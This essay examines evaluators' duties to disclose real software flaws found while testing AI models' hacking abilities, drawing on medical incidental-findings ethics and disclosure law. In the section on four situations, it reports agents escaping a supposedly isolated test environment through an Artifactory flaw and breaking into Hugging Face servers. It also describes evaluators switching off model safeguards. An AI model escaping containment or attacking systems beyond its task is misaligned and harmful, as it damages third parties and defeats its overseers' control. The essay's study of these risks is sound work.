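# What evaluators owe third parties when tests of AI models uncover real hazards

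## How tests of AI models come to find real hazards

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The laboratories that build models run these tests, usually before a release, as do specialist companies, university groups and government institutes. Some of the tests measure abilities that people could use to cause harm, such as breaking into software. During such a test, a model sometimes finds a way into a program that people outside the test rely on. The evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test, then knows of a danger to the program's makers, its users and any other third parties whose data or safety depends on it. Medical researchers have argued for decades about what they owe participants in a similar situation, when a brain scan for a memory study happens to show a tumour. The question is newer for AI because models rarely found real hazards until about 2025.

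The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a typical kind of security test. It builds cyber ranges, which are closed, simulated networks that resemble real ones, and gives an AI agent a task there, such as finding a protected piece of data. An agent is a model that can use tools to run commands, read the results and continue for many steps without a person directing it. One AISI exercise tested seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs. Other evaluators instead give the agent the code of a real program and tell it to produce an input that breaks the program.

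Evaluators often run these tests with the model's usual refusals reduced. Developers train models to decline requests that look like help with an attack, and some add a separate filter that blocks such exchanges. If these safeguards stay in place, the evaluator cannot tell how much of the score reflects them and how much reflects the model's ability. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, ran five coding agents against 13 Android applications. The two agents built on Anthropic's Claude models refused in 25.0% and 42.4% of their runs, although the team was using the access that Anthropic gives to verified security researchers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, reported results for an older Claude model because guardrails blocked the newer ones on the cloud service they used. According to *AI Safety* (2026), AISI switched off the developers' security filters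 in some of its tests to measure the most that the models could do. Reducing safeguards is sound practice if the aim is to learn what a model could do for somebody who got round them, but it also removes one of the things that would normally stop the model from attacking a target it should leave alone.

### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A flaw here means a defect in a program that lets someone do something the program's owner did not permit. Security researchers usually call it a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw.

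One of the discoveries by Zhang and colleagues shows the difference between a flaw and an exploit. Home Assistant is a home-automation program. Its phone app reports the phone's location to the user's server, which can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. The flaw was that, up to version 2026.5.2, the app accepted location messages from any other app on the same phone. The exploit was a malicious app that sent a forged location. One of the agents under test found the flaw and wrote the exploit, working on a copy of the software that the researchers hosted, so the test put nobody's door at risk.

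Nobody had reported this flaw before, so it was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Those people are the vendor of a commercial product or the maintainer, often unpaid, of an open-source project. Once a flaw is public, it normally receives a number in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known flaws. This one became CVE-2026-54318.

### Irregular's test system

Irregular is a company that tests models for large AI developers, to find out where a model needs safeguards before its wide release. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes a system the company built to study how models behave in adversarial settings. To make the tests more realistic, the company added code of the sort that organisations run in production. The system then began to flag bugs that turned out to be genuine, three of them zero-days, though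 the company writes that this "wasn't the original goal."

Two of the three flaws were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code repositories on one's own server. The more serious one involved webhooks, which are addresses the server contacts automatically when a repository changes. Soft Serve did not check these addresses, so a repository administrator could point the server at internal services and private networks, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-64522 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Tenable's *CVE-2025-64522* (2025) rates the flaw critical, though an attacker needs administrator rights over a repository to use it, which limits the danger where only trusted people have those rights. The milder flaw let users hide terminal control codes in names and other text, and so make false alerts appear on someone else's screen. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64494* (2025),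 from Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores it 4.6 out of 10.

The third flaw, in the JavaScript engine QuickJS, was a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker may be able to control what the program finds there. Irregular disclosed all three flaws to the maintainers and worked with them to release fixes immediately.

The episode is a useful baseline because nothing went wrong. There were few flaws, the maintainers responded, and the evaluator had the skill to confirm what its system had flagged. The episode also shows why such discoveries are hard to avoid. Irregular made its tests more realistic because realistic tests measure ability better, but that meant using real code, which contains flaws. An evaluator who used only invented puzzles would be much less likely to find a zero-day but would learn less about the model.

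### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, reports fuller numbers, including the false leads. The group collected 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that bombards programs with random inputs to see what fails, had found all of them, and the projects had fixed each one at least three months before it entered the collection. In the main task, a model received the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw.

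The researchers graded each input by running it on the program's old version and its patched version. They compiled both with sanitizers, which are built-in checks that stop a program and report an error when it misuses memory. An input succeeded if it crashed the old version but not the patched one, which indicates that it triggered the flaw the patch had removed.

Across all the models and agents, 759 inputs in 60 projects crashed the patched version as well. These counted as failures at the task, but a program that still crashes after its fix must have another flaw or a fix that did not work. Wang and colleagues ran the 759 inputs again on the newest version of each program, where 35 still caused a crash. They traced the causes by hand, removed the duplicates and found 9 flaws that nobody had reported, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. A comparison of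 error reports for the remaining crashes also revealed 18 old patches that had only partly repaired their flaw, one of which still affected a current release.

This led the researchers to search for flaws deliberately. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the newest versions of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw, and told the models to find whatever they could. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 zero-days. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes and 22 zero-days. Four zero-days appeared in both sets, so the search found 25 different flaws, and the two parts of the project together found 34.

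Most of these zero-days were less serious than the term suggests. Thirteen of the 34 occurred when a program followed an empty memory reference, and 11 when it ran out of stack space, often because of deeply nested input. Both kinds of error usually crash a program without giving an attacker control of it. Only one was an out-of-bounds write, which attackers can more often turn into a serious attack. A crash still matters a good deal if the program is a server that other people depend on. Wang and colleagues reported all 34 to the projects concerned, and 10 had patches as of the latest version of their paper.

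### Incidental and sought findings

CyberGym reports both kinds of discovery that an evaluator can make, incidental and sought. An incidental finding matters to someone's safety but is not what the test set out to learn. The 9 flaws from the reproduction task were incidental because the models had instructions to trigger something else. A sought finding also matters to someone's safety, but the researchers were looking for it, as with the 25 flaws from the open-ended search. The distinction makes no difference to the maintainer who has to repair the program, but it matters for the evaluator, who chose to search 431 projects and can hardly treat the resulting work as an accident.

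The 759 crashes came about by accident, but finding the 9 flaws took deliberate work. Somebody reran the inputs on current software and then investigated the 35 that still caused crashes. A group interested only in the success rate could have marked all 759 as wrong answers and never found the flaws.

A harder problem is that such findings no longer surprise anyone. In 2025 the best combination of model and agent solved 22% of the tasks in CyberGym. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the US standards institute NIST and two universities, concludes that by November 2026 agents could discover, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. In discovery and confirmation their results held up about as often as an expert's, even with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic had already reported in April that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands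 of serious flaws. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that later in the year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones in a suite called FrontierCyber, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top category.

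FrontierCyber deliberately tests models on finding zero-days in real systems, the kind of flaw Irregular had once come across by accident. Other evaluators have moved part of the way toward this. Lee and colleagues set models to trigger known bugs in browser engines and the Linux kernel, and their grading reruns every submitted input on the newest version of the software. The work exposed two unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one finding, a sandbox escape. Zhang and colleagues wrote checks for what an application must never allow, such as another app setting the phone's location, in order to catch flaws nobody had catalogued. Building and running their test turned up 23 previously unreported flaws. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) went further and used as test questions flaws that its researchers had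 reported privately and that still had no fix.

A finding that everyone expects can still be incidental, if the word describes what the test was for. A team that scans a thousand healthy volunteers for a memory study knows that some of the scans will show abnormalities, but those findings are incidental because the study wasn't designed to look for them.

Evaluators describe their own aims, so one who wanted lighter duties could declare a narrow purpose and still build a test that catches zero-days. The design of the test is therefore better evidence of its purpose than the declaration. Lee and colleagues need the newest version to judge whether an input hit the right bug, so unknown flaws are plausibly a by-product, although they also list finding such flaws among their research questions. The checks in MobileCybench exist partly to give credit for unknown flaws, which is close to seeking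 them. On this reading, many findings in late 2026 are still incidental, but that is a much weaker excuse than it was. Irregular could fairly say in 2025 that it had not planned for zero-days. An evaluator who now tests a strong model on real code, with refusals reduced, should expect some and can decide beforehand who will check them and whom to tell.

### Four situations

An evaluator's options for dealing with a hazard depend heavily on where it is. The simplest case is a flaw in the software under test, as with Soft Serve, Home Assistant and the CyberGym projects. The evaluator has the code, can usually demonstrate the flaw, and knows which project or company to contact.

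The flaw may instead lie in the evaluator's own tools. Test environments run on ordinary software, and an agent looking for a way to succeed may attack that software rather than its assigned target. *AI Safety* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the public internet through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that installed software packages in their supposedly isolated environment. An evaluator's first instinct in such a case is to repair its own system, but other organisations that run Artifactory have the same flaw and have not been warned about it.

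Some hazards have no single owner who can fix them. A flaw in V8 is a mild example. Google can correct the engine, but server software and desktop programs also use it, and their users are not safe until each product adopts the fix. A weakness in a widely used encryption method would be much worse. Thousands of products might contain the method, no vendor could withdraw it, and evaluators would have no obvious person to tell in confidence.

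Finally, the test itself can do the harm. The agents that got out through Artifactory went on to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards. Because the evaluator caused the damage here, it has duties to the victim whether or not it had any general obligation to help strangers. Lbath and colleagues cite similar events since then with models from Anthropic and Meta, some during the laboratories' own use of the models and some in external evaluations.

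## The duty to disclose: arguments from medical research

A psychologist scans a healthy volunteer's brain for a study of memory and notices a bulge on an artery. It may be an aneurysm, a weak spot in a blood vessel that can burst and kill. It may also be nothing, because research scans usually show less detail than diagnostic scans. The psychologist is not a doctor, made the volunteer no promises about her health, and was studying something else. Does he have to tell her?

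Most bioethicists think a researcher who notices a possible abnormality in a volunteer's brain scan has a duty to disclose it, at least once someone qualified has looked at the scan, but they disagree about why. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (Nix, 2026) lists four rival explanations: the general duty of rescue, the professional relationship between researcher and participant, the participant's partial entrustment of her health to the researcher, and distributive justice. Which explanation is right affects whether AI evaluators have a similar duty to third parties. A duty that comes from the volunteer's agreement to be scanned does not extend to people who agreed to nothing, such as the users of a program that an AI evaluator has learned how to break, but a duty owed to anyone in danger may.

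Telling people about a finding can also harm them. In *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues describes two real patients. One was a medical student in a memory study. The researcher noticed a mass on her scan, and she credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. The other collapsed during a marathon, and the emergency team happened to find a small brain tumour. She and her doctors decided to monitor it, and when the Commission wrote, she had been doing so anxiously for almost ten years, although the tumour might never affect her health.

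### Rescue

The simplest explanation doesn't require a special relationship between the psychologist and the volunteer. In an example by the philosopher Peter Singer, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and would only get muddy clothes by saving the child. Jeremy Bentham imagined a man carrying a lighted candle into a room strewn with gunpowder, while someone who knows about the powder and could save him with a warning lets him go in. By the same reasoning, the psychologist should make the phone call, since it takes little effort and the volunteer could die without it.

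Miller, Mello and Joffe, in *Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (2008), accept a duty to disclose the gravest incidental findings. They rely on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if doing so requires only a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Most incidental findings are not that serious, urgent or treatable, so they also consider Scanlon's weaker principle of helpfulness, which holds that someone who happens to know something that would save another person a lot of trouble should mention it unless there is a good reason not to.

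Miller and colleagues doubt that a duty of helpfulness applies between strangers. Suppose a doctor on the subway sees a mark on another passenger's skin that looks cancerous. They judge that speaking up would be admirable but that keeping quiet would wrong nobody. They cite a survey in four European countries in which only about a third of respondents would condone speaking up in a very similar case. They conclude that strangers have no duty to warn each other unless the conditions for a duty to rescue hold.

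This example is less decisive than they take it to be. Some skin cancers kill, and a warning takes little effort. Richardson, in *Incidental Findings and Ancillary-Care Obligations* (2008), mentions physicians who think that a melanoma seen on a stranger's neck at a bus stop may well call for rescue. People hold back partly because remarks about a stranger's body are intrusive. A private report to a software project isn't intrusive in that way, and many projects publish an address for such reports. The intuition that a stranger may keep quiet therefore only partly applies to software.

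Nix thinks rescue is the wrong model even within medicine, and disputes an argument by Koplin and colleagues that the duty of rescue obliges brain researchers to search for serious findings as well as disclose them. Nix observes that in the textbook examples, rescue places almost no burden on the rescuer or the person in danger, and the benefit is virtually certain. Brain findings seldom meet all these conditions. A false alarm sends a healthy person through needless tests, and a real abnormality may need no treatment. In one study of patients with a certain kind of symptomless brain cyst, 93 out of 98 had not needed surgery after ten years.

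A duty to rescue doesn't require near-certainty, though Nix is right that the person who hears the news may end up worse off. Somebody who sees a swimmer struggling and thinks she is probably drowning ought to act. Koplin and colleagues ask only that the harm be large relative to the burden of preventing it, so a modest chance of preventing a death can justify a fair chance of an unnecessary hospital visit. Nix's figures are better read as a reason to check findings before reporting them, and not to report trivial ones.

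### What researchers owe to participants

The duty to rescue requires researchers to disclose a possible aneurysm, but not a finding that is merely worth knowing about. Several writers have therefore looked for a duty that arises from the research itself.

Miller and colleagues begin by rejecting two simple views. One is that a researcher owes participants only what the consent form promises, which they think would excuse too much. The other is that a researcher who is also a doctor owes participants what a doctor owes a patient. Doctors undertake to act in the patient's best interests, whereas researchers undertake to answer a question while keeping the risks to participants low.

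Miller and colleagues argue from the example of a plumber who sees subtle signs of termites while repairing a pipe in somebody's basement. He has no contract to deal with termites, but he could only see the signs because the owner let him into the house, and he recognises them when the owner would not. Miller and colleagues think he must tell the owner. They hold that a duty to respond arises when there is a professional relationship, the other person has consented to give the professional access to private information, and that access happens to reveal something that bears on the person's welfare. They apply this to a Minnesota court case, *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), in which an insurance company hired a doctor to examine a man who was claiming compensation after a car accident. The doctor found signs of an aneurysm in the man's aorta and told the company but not the man. Miller and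 colleagues think the doctor should have told him, even though the man was not his patient.

Richardson explains the duty by entrustment, and his main example is a lawyer called Marvin. On a long flight, the passenger beside Marvin describes a lawsuit he plans to file. Marvin realises that the claim will lapse in three days, but he is tired and goes to sleep without saying so. In a second version, the same man comes to Marvin's office as a possible client, and Marvin declines the case, again without mentioning the deadline. Richardson thinks Marvin fails in a special obligation only in the second version, because there he agreed, as a lawyer, to receive the man's private information.

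Medical researchers need a participant's permission to collect information that the participant would otherwise have a right to keep private, and by accepting that information they take on some responsibility for responding to it. They therefore have a duty of ancillary care, meaning medical care that participants need but the study does not require. In Richardson's account, the scope of this duty is limited to information that the researchers needed permission to collect. Its strength depends on how much difference the care would make, how far the participant depends on the researchers for it, how long and intense their relationship is, and how much gratitude the researchers owe the participant, all weighed against the burden on the research.

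Two of Richardson's examples show how much the results can differ. Researchers who find worms in the African children they are studying must supply deworming pills, which are cheap and effective. A team in Benin discovered that a participant had an ectopic pregnancy and needed urgent surgery, but the nearest suitable hospital was in a neighbouring country's capital. The team decided to pay for the operation. Richardson admires that sort of commitment but doubts that the team had a duty to pay.

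Graham, Hallowell and colleagues (2021), in *Taking it to the bank*, object that Miller and colleagues never explain why being a professional should create such duties. A lawyer negotiating for one client may learn something that would help another of her clients. She has the expertise, the access and a professional relationship with both, yet she has no duty to pass the information on and should instead declare a conflict of interest. Graham and colleagues also think that the plumber's duty disappears if the owner told him to look only at the pipes. In their view, whether a professional has the duty depends on which interests someone has entrusted to them. The objection is a good one, and it weakens Miller's account more than Richardson's, because Richardson explains what the participant hands over and why that matters.

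Other reasons for disclosure add less to the case. In *The Law of Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research*, Wolf, Paradise and Caga-anan mention reciprocity, the idea that participants deserve something in return for helping the researchers. Graham and colleagues reply that thanks, or a summary of the study's results, could repay that debt as well. Wolf, Paradise and Caga-anan also give a reason unrelated to the participant's welfare. If a volunteer is wrongly assumed to be normal, her scan can distort the results. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a model finds a flaw they didn't know about and they mark its answer wrong.

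### Which findings to disclose

Every explanation so far allows that some findings are not worth passing on. *Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Wolf, Lawrenz and colleagues, 2008) gives the best-known rule for sorting them. Before telling anyone, the researcher should check that the scan is sound and belongs to the right person and, if necessary, ask a specialist whether the finding looks real and important. Whether to disclose it then depends on the likely balance of benefit and burden for the participant. The last column of the table below roughly translates this rule to software.

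| Likely net benefit to the participant | Medical findings | What the researcher should do | Comparable software finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A condition likely to be life-threatening, or a grave one that can be avoided or eased | Disclose, unless the participant chose not to know | A confirmed flaw that lets outsiders take control of a widely used server |
| Possible | A grave or serious condition that nothing can change, but that the participant would probably want to know about | May disclose, unless the participant chose not to know | A serious flaw in a product that its maker has abandoned |
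| Unlikely | A condition of little importance, or one whose importance nobody can establish | Do not disclose | A crash that nobody can reproduce or explain |

Medical standards for disclosure do not fit software flaws exactly. Wolf and colleagues advise silence about minor conditions because the news would worry people and send them for tests. A maintainer who hears of a small, well-documented bug can fix it, and attackers sometimes combine several small flaws into a serious attack. Evaluators should therefore apply a lower threshold of severity to flaws they have confirmed themselves than researchers apply to confirmed medical findings.

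The larger difference is that a software flaw becomes more dangerous when attackers learn of it, whereas an aneurysm is no more likely to burst because the volunteer knows about it. Nobody can tell every user of a popular program about a flaw without also telling attackers. Wolf and colleagues want researchers to inform the participant directly, and they object to informing only her doctor because that would take the decision away from her. For software, it is usually right to tell the maintainer before the users, because the maintainer can fix the flaw and most users cannot.

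#### The Commission's classes

*Anticipate and Communicate* sorts findings by how they came about. An anticipatable incidental finding is one already known to be associated with the test, such as an aneurysm on a brain scan. An unanticipatable one could not have been predicted from current science. A secondary finding is one the tester looks for although it is not the main target, and a discovery finding comes from a broad test meant to reveal anything of interest.

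These classes describe AI evaluations quite well. CyberGym's reproduction task produced incidental findings, which are now anticipatable, and its open-ended search produced discovery findings. The browser flaws that Lee and colleagues found were close to secondary findings. Evaluators deliberately look for both secondary and discovery findings, but in an open-ended search it is harder to predict whom the results will concern.

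The Commission expected findings to move between classes. When professional bodies recognise that a test regularly reveals something important and treatable, they may tell practitioners to look for it deliberately. The Commission based its advice on four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice and fairness, and what it called intellectual freedom and responsibility. The last principle protects researchers' freedom to explore while holding them responsible for what they do, and it applies unchanged to AI evaluators.

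Kim, Hsu and colleagues, in *Incidental Findings in Deep Phenotyping Research*, describe a difficulty even closer to AI evaluation. They consider psychiatric studies that combine medical data with data from participants' phones and wearable devices, usually using machine learning. An algorithm might infer, for instance, that a participant has overdosed. Guidelines from genetics and imaging require clear medical benefit for disclosure, which depends partly on how certain the result is, but the purpose of the study may be to find out how accurate the algorithm is. An evaluator has the same problem when a model reports a serious flaw, because the test is meant to establish how reliable such reports are. The evaluator needs some independent confirmation before a duty to tell anyone can arise.

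#### A right to know

*The Right to Know* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2018) argues that medical benefit is too narrow a standard for disclosure. A man who pays child support has a strong interest in learning that the child is not his, even though the fact is of no medical use to him. Someone with a genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease may want to plan for it even if no treatment exists. Many bioethicists accept a right not to know such things, and the paper argues that the usual reasons for that right also support a right to know. If people should control information about themselves, they must also be able to choose to receive it.

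They limit the duty to what a person can be expected to understand, because information she will badly misunderstand does not help her run her life. They also cite a survey of 105 participants in brain-imaging studies, in which 97% wanted to hear about incurable malignancies and 91% about benign abnormalities. These preferences are some evidence of people's interests, but they don't settle how much work researchers must do to satisfy them.

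The argument applies to software only in a limited way, because a flaw in a program is not a fact about its users in the way that a gene is a fact about the person who carries it. Users still have an interest in knowing that a program that holds their medical records or unlocks their front door is unsafe, even when no repair exists, because they could stop using it. That is a reason to tell them eventually, in words they can follow, but a weak reason to tell them before anyone has tried to repair the program, because the announcement would also put users who never hear of it at risk.

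### A flaw in a stranger's software

Now suppose an evaluator downloads an open-source program and tells a model to attack it. The model finds a flaw that would let an outsider run commands on any server that uses the program, and the evaluator's staff confirm it. The maintainers have never dealt with the evaluator. Thousands of people keep data on such servers, and few of them have heard of the program, let alone the evaluator.

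Under Richardson's account, the evaluator owes the maintainers and users nothing. The evaluator needed nobody's permission to read public code and received nobody's private information, so the finding falls outside the scope of the duty, however strong that duty might otherwise be. Miller's account fails for similar reasons, since the evaluator had no professional relationship with either group. Reciprocity may support a weak claim by the maintainers, because they gave away code that made the evaluation possible. A careful report would be a fitting way to thank them, but a donation might also be enough.

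*Taking it to the bank* considers the nearest medical parallel, which is what researchers owe to people they have never met, whose scans or genetic data they obtained from an archive. Graham and colleagues conclude that none of the usual arguments obliges such researchers to disclose individual findings. The argument from a duty to rescue fails in most cases for practical reasons. The researchers may not know whose data they hold, years may have passed, and the person may already have had treatment or died. The archive may owe more, depending on what it offered contributors.

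Richardson (2012), writing with a Stanford bioethicist, tried to extend entrustment to cases where a researcher and a contributor have no direct contact, arguing that a chain of special responsibilities can still link them. In software, however, the first link in that chain is usually missing. Users may trust a vendor, but when an evaluator simply downloads the vendor's program, the vendor has not passed that trust on to anyone.

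The practical obstacles that weaken the case for rescue in archive research are also much smaller here. The evaluator knows which project is at risk, can usually find someone to contact, and can run the exploit on the newest version to check whether the finding is out of date. One report can lead to a repair that protects everyone who installs it. For a serious, confirmed flaw in a widely used program, the case for rescue is stronger than for most of the brain findings that Nix discusses.

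The duty to disclose is weaker for ordinary flaws like most of those in CyberGym, where the harm is smaller and a report does not always lead to a repair. Reporting one flaw is an easy rescue, but reporting a thousand may not be, either for the evaluator or for the unpaid maintainer who has to read the reports. The moral arguments do not settle how much of this work an evaluator must accept, which depends on the burdens that arise when it checks its results.

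Relationships still matter in some evaluations. A vendor that lends the evaluator private source code or an account on a live system has entrusted it with something, and the evaluator owes the vendor a report of even the minor flaws it finds. An evaluator can also lead people to rely on it. Miller and colleagues describe a patient who has a chest X-ray after a bicycle accident. The doctor sees a mass in her lung and says nothing, and she later ignores a cough because she assumes the X-ray was clear. Similarly, maintainers who know that an expert team has tested their program may take the team's silence to mean that it found nothing wrong. The team has encouraged that belief, so it would leave them worse off if it kept a flaw to itself.

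Commercial evaluators may also be tempted to report a hazard only to their client, who is normally the developer of the AI model. An evaluator that does this with a zero-day has done roughly what the insurance company's doctor did in *Spaulding*. The parallel is incomplete, because the doctor had examined the injured man with his consent, while the evaluator has no such connection with the software's users. But in both cases the report goes to someone who is in no danger, and a duty of rescue is owed to the people in danger.

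### Responsibility for new knowledge

If Bentham's onlooker had scattered the gunpowder himself, he would owe the man with the candle a warning because he had made the room dangerous, and inconvenience would not excuse him from giving it. Some of an evaluator's duties are likewise duties not to harm people, which most moral theories treat as stricter than duties to help them.

Although the evaluator did not create the flaw, which may have been in the program for years, the test revealed a defect that perhaps nobody knew about. Often it also produced a working exploit, which sits in a log file with the steps the model took to find the flaw. Staff, contractors and the model's developer may be able to read that file, and a thief could steal it. The evaluator therefore has to protect what the test produced, even when the flaw is too minor to create a duty of rescue.

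An evaluator might answer that deleting the file would put everyone back where they started. This is a fair reply if the model is weak or unusual, although staff would still remember what they had seen. It is less convincing if the developer is about to release the model, because the test has then shown that an ordinary customer may soon be able to find the same flaw, at least if safeguards fail. Deleting the file would not reduce that danger. The developer bears more of this responsibility than an outside evaluator, because it decides whether and when others get the model's abilities. But the outside evaluator also knows about the danger and can reduce it by reporting it.

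Richardson quotes the philosopher Barbara Herman on a milder way of acquiring responsibility. If someone offers a stranger an aspirin and it makes him ill, she is the first person who should get him help. An evaluator likewise acquires some responsibility by contacting a maintainer about a flaw. It would be wrong to send an alarming message and then ignore the maintainer's questions.

### Bystanders and warnings

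In medical ethics, bystanders are people whom a study puts at risk even though they are not taking part, such as the relatives of a volunteer who might pass on an infection. The standard rules contain little about them because they were designed for dealings between researchers and volunteers, overseen by an ethics board. Guidelines now differ widely. Some barely mention bystanders, while others protect them more strictly than participants, who had the chance to refuse.

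Who should protect bystanders from research risks is an open question in the United States. *Third-Party Risks in Research*, an article in *IRB: Ethics & Human Research*, discusses whether ethics boards should be responsible for these risks at all, and points out that genetic research can harm whole groups as well as individuals. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) held a workshop on the subject in 2021. The programme lists talks by Jonathan Kimmelman, on why protecting bystanders is good ethics and policy, and by David Resnik, on a framework that boards and researchers could use to review such risks (OHRP, 2021).

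Software users are much more like bystanders than participants, because they did not volunteer, had no chance to refuse, and may gain nothing from the evaluation. Participants can usually claim something from the researcher, such as information about their health, whereas a bystander's first claim is that the study should not add to the dangers she already faces. That claim applies to an exploit that evaluators store, or to an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks a real company. It applies less well to a flaw that existed before the evaluation, so users' claims about such a flaw must still rest on a duty to rescue.

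A well-known American case on warning third parties fills part of the gap. A patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty came from the psychologist's relationship with the patient, even though he had no relationship with Tarasoff.

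An evaluator's relationship with the model under test is comparable to a therapist's with a patient, but the evaluator has far more control. If the test shows that the model can break into a particular program, and other people will soon have the model, the program's maintainers are an identifiable party to warn. The comparison is limited because the patient had announced a plan to kill, whereas a model that finds a flaw on instruction threatens nobody by itself. Users of a flawed program also often can't use a warning to protect themselves, as Tarasoff could have. As a moral analogy, *Tarasoff* supports a duty to warn when the evaluator can foresee a danger from the model and knows who could prevent it, though this doesn't settle whether a court would agree.

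### Computer security's own ethics

Computer security researchers dealt with strangers' systems long before AI agents could. The *Menlo Report* (2012), written by researchers and lawyers and published by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the principles of American medical research ethics to computing. It keeps respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and adds respect for law and public interest, which includes being open about methods and results and accountable for one's actions.

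The *Menlo Report* fits AI evaluation better than the participant model does because it recognizes that computer research often affects people who are not research subjects. Its principle of respect for persons extends to individuals who are not the targets of a study but feel its effects, and its principle of beneficence calls for a systematic assessment of harms and benefits to everyone concerned. An evaluator who followed this advice would have to consider a program's users before testing it. The principles don't rank the people affected, though, and they give no guidance for cases where being open about results would itself put people in danger.

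*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), by Tadayoshi Kohno, Yasemin Acar and Wulf Loh, presents invented dilemmas in which reasoning from consequences and reasoning from rights and duties lead to different answers. In one, researchers discover an unfixable flaw in an implanted medical device. An attack is very unlikely, and patients who hear about the flaw may live in fear or give up a device that is helping them, so silence seems to have the best consequences. But the patients also have a claim to know about a risk inside their own bodies and to decide what to do about it.

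Kohno, Acar and Loh deliberately do not say which answer is right. Their dilemma is useful because it has no maintainer, who would normally make the choice easier. If someone can repair a flaw, reporting it privately protects users and only delays their learning of it, but if nobody can, their safety and their right to know may conflict permanently. Schaefer and Savulescu would lean towards telling the patients, provided that the patients could understand how small the risk was. The case for silence is often stronger for a flaw in ordinary software, because a public warning could also make an attack more likely.

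### Who is owed what

People whom the evaluation itself has put in danger have the strongest claims on the evaluator. The evaluator owes them protection from its exploits and its agents, and a prompt warning if either escapes its control. Because this is a duty not to harm, expense is a poor excuse for neglecting it, and an evaluator that cannot afford to keep its exploits secure has a reason not to produce them.

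The next group is users of a program with a serious, confirmed flaw. An evaluator owes them a reasonable effort to get the flaw repaired, even though they have no connection with the evaluator. The duty weakens as the flaw becomes less severe or less certain, and as reporting becomes more burdensome. Reporting a minor bug in a stranger's program is helpful but not a duty. An evaluator that already has a clear, reproducible result should normally report it, but does no great wrong by working on worse flaws first.

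Evaluators usually owe maintainers and vendors a private report with enough detail to act on. In most cases they owe it because the recipients can protect users, and only sometimes because the recipients entrusted something to the evaluator. So if a maintainer ignores the report or refuses to repair the flaw, the evaluator still has a duty to the users and must consider what else would protect them. A vendor that shared private code has a claim of its own, which covers lesser findings and may include keeping its secrets, but that claim cannot require the evaluator to leave people in serious danger.

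An evaluator owes its client, usually an AI developer, whatever the contract promises. A promise of confidentiality is a reason to keep the client's model and methods private. It is a much weaker reason to keep quiet about hazards in a third party's software, since the people at risk never agreed to the promise.

Government evaluators such as AISI may owe somewhat more than private ones. Nix reports a justice-based account on which publicly funded medical researchers act as agents of a state that owes its citizens basic care, and so have a duty to disclose. If a state also owes its citizens some protection against attacks on the systems they depend on, its own testers have some responsibility to disclose serious flaws they find in those systems. This argument does not extend to users in other countries, whose claim to disclosure would have to rest on the duty of rescue, which applies wherever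 they live.

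## What the law requires

In most places, an evaluator that finds a serious flaw in someone else's software has no legal duty to report it. The biggest exception is for evaluators that also sell software, as the large AI laboratories do. European law puts the main duty to report on the companies that sell the software, and American law generally lets the finder choose whether to report. China's rules go further, though experts disagree about how far.

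### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware sold in the EU. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

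Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. The online platform for these reports is also running, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the duty covers products that were already on the market.

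Most evaluators fall outside this duty because of two definitions in Article 3 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024). Manufacturers are people or companies that develop products, or have them developed, and market them under their own name or trademark. An evaluator that downloads and tests Soft Serve does not become its manufacturer. Open-source stewards, such as foundations that give a project sustained support, must also report, but only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The Irish government's summary, NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), says that "all entities" must now report, which is broader than the Act.

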